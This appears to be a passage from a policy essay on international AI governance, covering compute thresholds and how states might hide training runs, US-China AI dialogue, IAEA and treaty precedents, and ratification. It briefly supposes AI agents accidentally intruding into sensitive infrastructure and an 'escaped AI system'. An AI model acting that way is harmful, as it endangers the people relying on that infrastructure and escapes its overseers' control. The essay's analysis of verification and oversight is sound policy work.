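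Monitors would probably catch an attempt to build a new frontier model, but they could easily miss a run just over the limit. Nvidia's B200 chip can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If a lab uses half of that capacity, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes roughly 100 chips for seven weeks. Those chips fit into 13 servers, which a determined government could hide. A run a hundred times larger would need 10,000 chips for the same period, along with a power supply that satellites and utility records would reveal.

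The limit would also have to move. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed halves every *h* months, a limit *C* that is meant to hold capability steady has to fall over time:

*C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/h)*

A 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues put *h* at about eight months for language models. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to drop to about 3.5 × 10²³ after one year and 4.4 × 10²² after three. A run at the three-year limit would need only four or five chips for the same seven weeks. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by also restricting research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier.

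Research is much harder to police than chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. An American engineer who reported a secret project might lose her job but could go to a newspaper and a court, while a Chinese engineer could go to prison. The same rule would therefore expose American violations more often than Chinese ones, unless inspectors could interview staff in private and help informants leave the country. Limits on research also restrict what scientists may publish, which a democracy should find harder to accept than a limit on data centres.

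Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would also sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course is riskier. One such pathway is chip monitoring, since a government that knows what every computer is doing can use that knowledge against dissidents. Monitoring only large clusters and sending the data to an international body could reduce this danger.

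An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this reflects power, and say that having fewer members makes the agreement easier to change. Kumari asks whether the rest of the world can have a say if two powers set the pace. Other states could join the coalition, but would need both founders' agreement to get a seat on the council. The coalition could meanwhile sanction them and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects. At the start, only American voters would be able to vote out a government that sits on the council.

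### A body led by the United States, with China inside

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI supports a US-led global body with China as a member. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk releases. The report does not mention a voting rule or inspectors.

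OpenAI's national security principles concern how governments use AI. Making rules with China would be consistent with them if the shared body only set tests and passed on warnings, because each country would still decide for itself how to use the technology, and China's government would have no say over the American army or police. It would be inconsistent if the body could approve or forbid releases in other countries.

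"Led" could mean anything from chairing to holding a veto. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), major changes need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so the United States can block them alone. China has about 6%, although its economy is the second largest in the world. In 2010 the members agreed to give China and other emerging economies a larger share. The US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015, and by then China had recruited 56 other founding members for a development bank of its own.

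An AI body on the IMF's model would give an elected government the final word, but it would also give China a reason to build up a competing organization. A competing organization matters more for AI than for lending, because a lab that can choose between two safety authorities will prefer the more lenient one, whereas a country can borrow from both banks.

### Bodies open to every state

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Beijing Review's *Charting global governance for Ai* (2026) reports that the panel presented its first assessment at the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make binding decisions, and their mandate excludes military AI. Even so, the United States voted against the list of panel members, which passed by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026.

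Ghana and the other states outside the main AI initiatives have a vote in these bodies from the beginning, which no other design gives them. However, an assembly of 193 governments is slow and tends to agree on general language. Ryan wants the UN to work with regional organizations and independent assessors, who could do the technical work faster. But they would still need access to the labs, and the states that have labs are the most reluctant to grant it. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

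China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and China has since launched it. The World Internet Conference presents the proposal as part of China's contribution to global governance, alongside an action plan for balancing development with safety. In its report, the conference favours a framework centred on the UN and criticizes export controls as a product of zero-sum thinking. Many poorer countries share that complaint because they want computing power too.

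An organization that one power founded in its own city has the same problem as a body led from Washington. Members will want to know who appoints the staff, who pays them, and whether the organization would ever publish a finding against a Chinese lab. It could still train regulators in countries that have none, and it gives Chinese officials a forum where they have to explain their own safety rules to foreigners.

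The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, in England, show how much governments will sign when nothing binds them:

| Summit | China's part | The United States' part |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed the declaration on serious risks; did not join the smaller group that agreed on testing new models | Signed the declaration and joined the testing group |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Sent a representative but did not sign the ministers' statement; the Chinese lab Zhipu signed the companies' safety commitments | Signed the statement |
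| Paris, February 2025 | Signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed a voluntary declaration | Endorsed it too |

China took part in every summit, and the United States refused to sign the main text at one of them. This record makes it hard to claim that China will not discuss AI safety with others. It is much weaker evidence of whether China would accept limits, because no government has been asked at a summit to open a data centre to inspection or cancel a training run.

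### The dialogue that already exists

The Biden administration held only one round of talks on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024. The Trump administration resumed them in September 2026. The US and Chinese teams held "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At their summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to make the dialogue regular and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

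*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, both describing an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue that would next meet "by November", while China's State Council writes "AI" and "in November". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use its term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese statement did not use it.

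Neither statement defines an incident. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the hotline. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents did with other targets. The government responsible would have to convince the other that it was not attacking. A hotline helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined.

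Economic officials lead the dialogue. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led the September round, and that officials were preparing the next one within the two countries' trade talks. This gives the dialogue the attention of senior officials, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

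Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He added that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Two months earlier he had said that the United States could not pause because the Chinese wouldn't. Talking to China about testing is consistent with that claim and is a step towards finding out whether it is true.

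Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their meeting was not the promised exchange. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. The report was published before that date, so it does not show whether the round took place.

Bessent also said after the Shenzhen summit that both leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments announced it. Without a written text, officers cannot train to follow a promise and legislators cannot ask whether anyone has broken it.

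Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Institute for Progress recommends a less ambitious use of the dialogue, in which the two governments would jointly write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways to verify limits, so that these are ready if leaders later want an agreement. It notes that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The two governments would need verification in place to agree to a slowdown quickly, and preparing it does not commit them to one.

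### How nuclear inspectors dealt with rivals

The best-known precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Neither the agency nor the treaty requires members to have a particular form of government. Admission to the agency depends on whether a candidate is able and willing to carry out its obligations and act in accordance with the UN Charter. The United States and the Soviet Union both sat on the board from the start. Today the board has 35 members, and no state has a veto. The outgoing board designates 13 of the members, mainly for their nuclear technology, and the conference of all member states elects the rest.

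Members did once act on a government's treatment of its own people. In 1977 the board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt, largely because of apartheid, and in 1979 the conference rejected South Africa's delegates. South Africa had not joined the treaty and was secretly building six nuclear weapons. It later dismantled them and joined in 1991, three years before its first election open to citizens of every race. Inspectors checked its account. Losing the seat neither caused the weapons programme, which was already under way, nor stopped it. The commitment South Africa made by joining was good for its people, although most of them had no vote in the government that made it.

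Inspection starts when a state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the state's records, and leave cameras and seals behind. Their unit is the "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for one bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). If either material is unused, they aim to detect a missing significant quantity within a month.

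This procedure works poorly for material that a state hides. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the board approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places at short notice. The agency still cannot force a state to comply. It can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, where five powers have a veto. In 1992 inspectors' samples contradicted North Korea's declaration, but the country refused further access, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

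The treaty privileges the same five powers, recognizing them as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They can keep their weapons and choose which civilian facilities inspectors may see, while other members must submit all their nuclear material to inspection. In exchange, the five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline. China qualified because it had tested its first bomb in 1964, but its government denounced the treaty as a way to preserve the superpowers' monopoly and did not join until 1992. A treaty can therefore last for decades without one of the states it most needs, and that state may still join later.

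Unlike the treaty, an AI agreement would have to restrain the most advanced states first. A closer precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union both destroyed a whole class of their own missiles. Each side could check that the other was complying, and for 13 years each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

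The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI also fails for physical reasons. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. The computation needed for a dangerous model falls every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes very little. Seismographs around the world can detect a nuclear test, but a successful training run produces no such signal. AI inspectors would therefore have to concentrate on chips and electricity, and would know much less about algorithms and copied models.

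Private companies also hold most of the material. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention routinely visit commercial chemical plants and have rules to protect trade secrets, so this is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Time may be the greater problem. The UN General Assembly first called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, but governments did not sign one until 1968, and frontier models could change beyond recognition in seven years.

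### Whether a seat helps an unaccountable government

Many people object that giving China's government a seat lends standing to rulers their people cannot remove and lets those rulers weaken the rules from inside. The usual reply is that an agreement on shared dangers needs oversight of compliance but doesn't require members to share values. The two objections need separate tests, because a government might gain standing without weakening the rules.

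Making AI rules together with China would probably add little to its government's standing. That government has held a permanent seat on the UN Security Council since 1971, and few people would think better of it for attending a committee on chip inspections. Governments can also make concessions in return for recognition. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union won acceptance of Europe's post-war borders and in return signed provisions on human rights. The following year, dissidents in Moscow founded a group to monitor compliance. The authorities imprisoned many of its members, but the dissidents could cite provisions their government had signed. An AI agreement would offer Chinese critics less, unless it also required governments to publish accident reports and test results.

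The danger of weaker rules is more serious, and there is good evidence for it in bodies that judge how governments treat their people. In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted on whether to debate the UN's own findings on Xinjiang. China was a member and campaigned against the debate. The proposal lost 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions.

Bodies that check physical facts do better, but governments can still obstruct them. In November 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the mandate of investigators who had blamed Syria, its ally, for a chemical attack. The following June, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the convention's own inspectors name those responsible. The outcomes differed because a single government could stop an investigation in the Security Council but not under the convention. Shared values don't explain the difference, since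 Russia and Syria belonged to both the United Nations and the convention.

Control over compliance can be put in figures. Suppose a government gains *G* from cheating if nobody notices and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, and the chance of being caught is *d*. It has reason to comply when:

*d × L > (1 − d) × G*

A government might hide a six-month training run in one of its 100 monitored data centres. If inspectors visit 10 centres at random each month, and a visit always reveals an illegal run, they have a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing it every time. The chance of detection, *d*, is therefore 47%, and the penalty has to be larger than the gain to deter cheating. If inspectors visit 30 centres a month, *d* rises to 88% and a penalty of about a seventh of the gain is enough. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the government is elected.

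Regime type still affects these quantities. A free press and independent courts raise *d*, so cheating is harder to hide in the United States than in China, and inspectors would need more access in China to detect it as reliably. *L* depends on whether other members would punish a country they trade with. The gain may be largest for a government that believes the first superintelligence will determine who rules the world, and either government could believe that.

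The reply about shared dangers also fails if the danger is not the same for both sides. An escaped AI system threatens everyone, but China's technical standard for AI safety also lists undermining the socialist system as a risk. If negotiators wrote common tests for "safe" models without defining the word, Chinese officials could ask for censorship as a safety measure. An agreement should therefore list the dangers it covers, such as loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons, and expressly exclude political content.

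The case for giving China's government a seat is stronger than the objection, provided its powers are limited. It should be able to vote on inspection procedures that apply to its own labs, but not to block an inspection, suppress a finding or vote on a complaint against itself. The United States would have to accept the same restrictions. That may be the harder condition to meet, since an American president who rejects "globalist regulation" is unlikely to let foreigners inspect a data centre in Texas unless the United States can veto the inspection.

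### Ratification and what it leaves out

Ratification gives a democracy's representatives a chance to refuse what its executive has negotiated. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty. The Senate approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 83 votes to 15 in 1969 and rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1999. In Britain, the House of Commons can repeatedly delay ratification. The European Parliament must consent to most of the EU's important treaties.

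A Senate vote on a treaty meets several standards of democratic process, because legislators read a public text, hear its opponents and face voters afterwards. But the vote is imperfect even as a measure of American opinion. Each state has two senators, so senators from the 17 smallest states could block a treaty while representing less than 8% of the population. A president can also make an executive agreement without the Senate. Such an agreement is quick to make and suits a hotline, but the next president can abandon it just as quickly. Even a treaty offers limited protection, since Trump withdrew from the missile treaty with Russia in 2019 without a vote in Congress.

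Another problem is that an AI agreement's most important terms would change after ratification. Scher and colleagues expect the parties to adjust the computing thresholds while the agreement is in force. Senators who had approved a limit of 10²⁴ might later learn that the council had lowered it to 10²³ or raised it to 10²⁵. In the ratifying statute, a legislature could set a range within which its government may vote, require legislative approval for changes outside that range, and have a committee with security clearance review the inspection reports. The government could still act at once in an emergency, provided that its decision lapsed unless the legislature confirmed it within, say, 60 days.

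All four designs could include such controls, but the controls would have more effect in some than in others. In Amodei's plan, parliaments could review the standards democracies agree among themselves and any later deal with China. In an agreement run by two governments, Congress would be the only elected legislature with real leverage at the start. The UN bodies do not issue binding rules, so parliaments have little to ratify there, but they can tell their governments what to argue for.

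Making AI rules by treaty would not give people in China a say in them. China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify important treaties, so the committee would vote on the agreement, and its approval would make the agreement valid in Chinese law. But the Communist Party controls the committee. A vote in the US Senate cannot make up for this, because Americans have no authority to accept a risk on behalf of people in China.

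Democratic legislatures can protect some interests of Chinese citizens by attaching conditions to their approval of an agreement with China. They could insist that both governments publish the agreement's thresholds and incident reports in Chinese as well as English, and that nobody use data from chip monitoring to identify individual users. They could also require inspectors to accept confidential evidence from Chinese engineers. Chinese citizens would learn more about the risks and might be safer, but they would still have no way to remove the officials who accepted those risks on their behalf.
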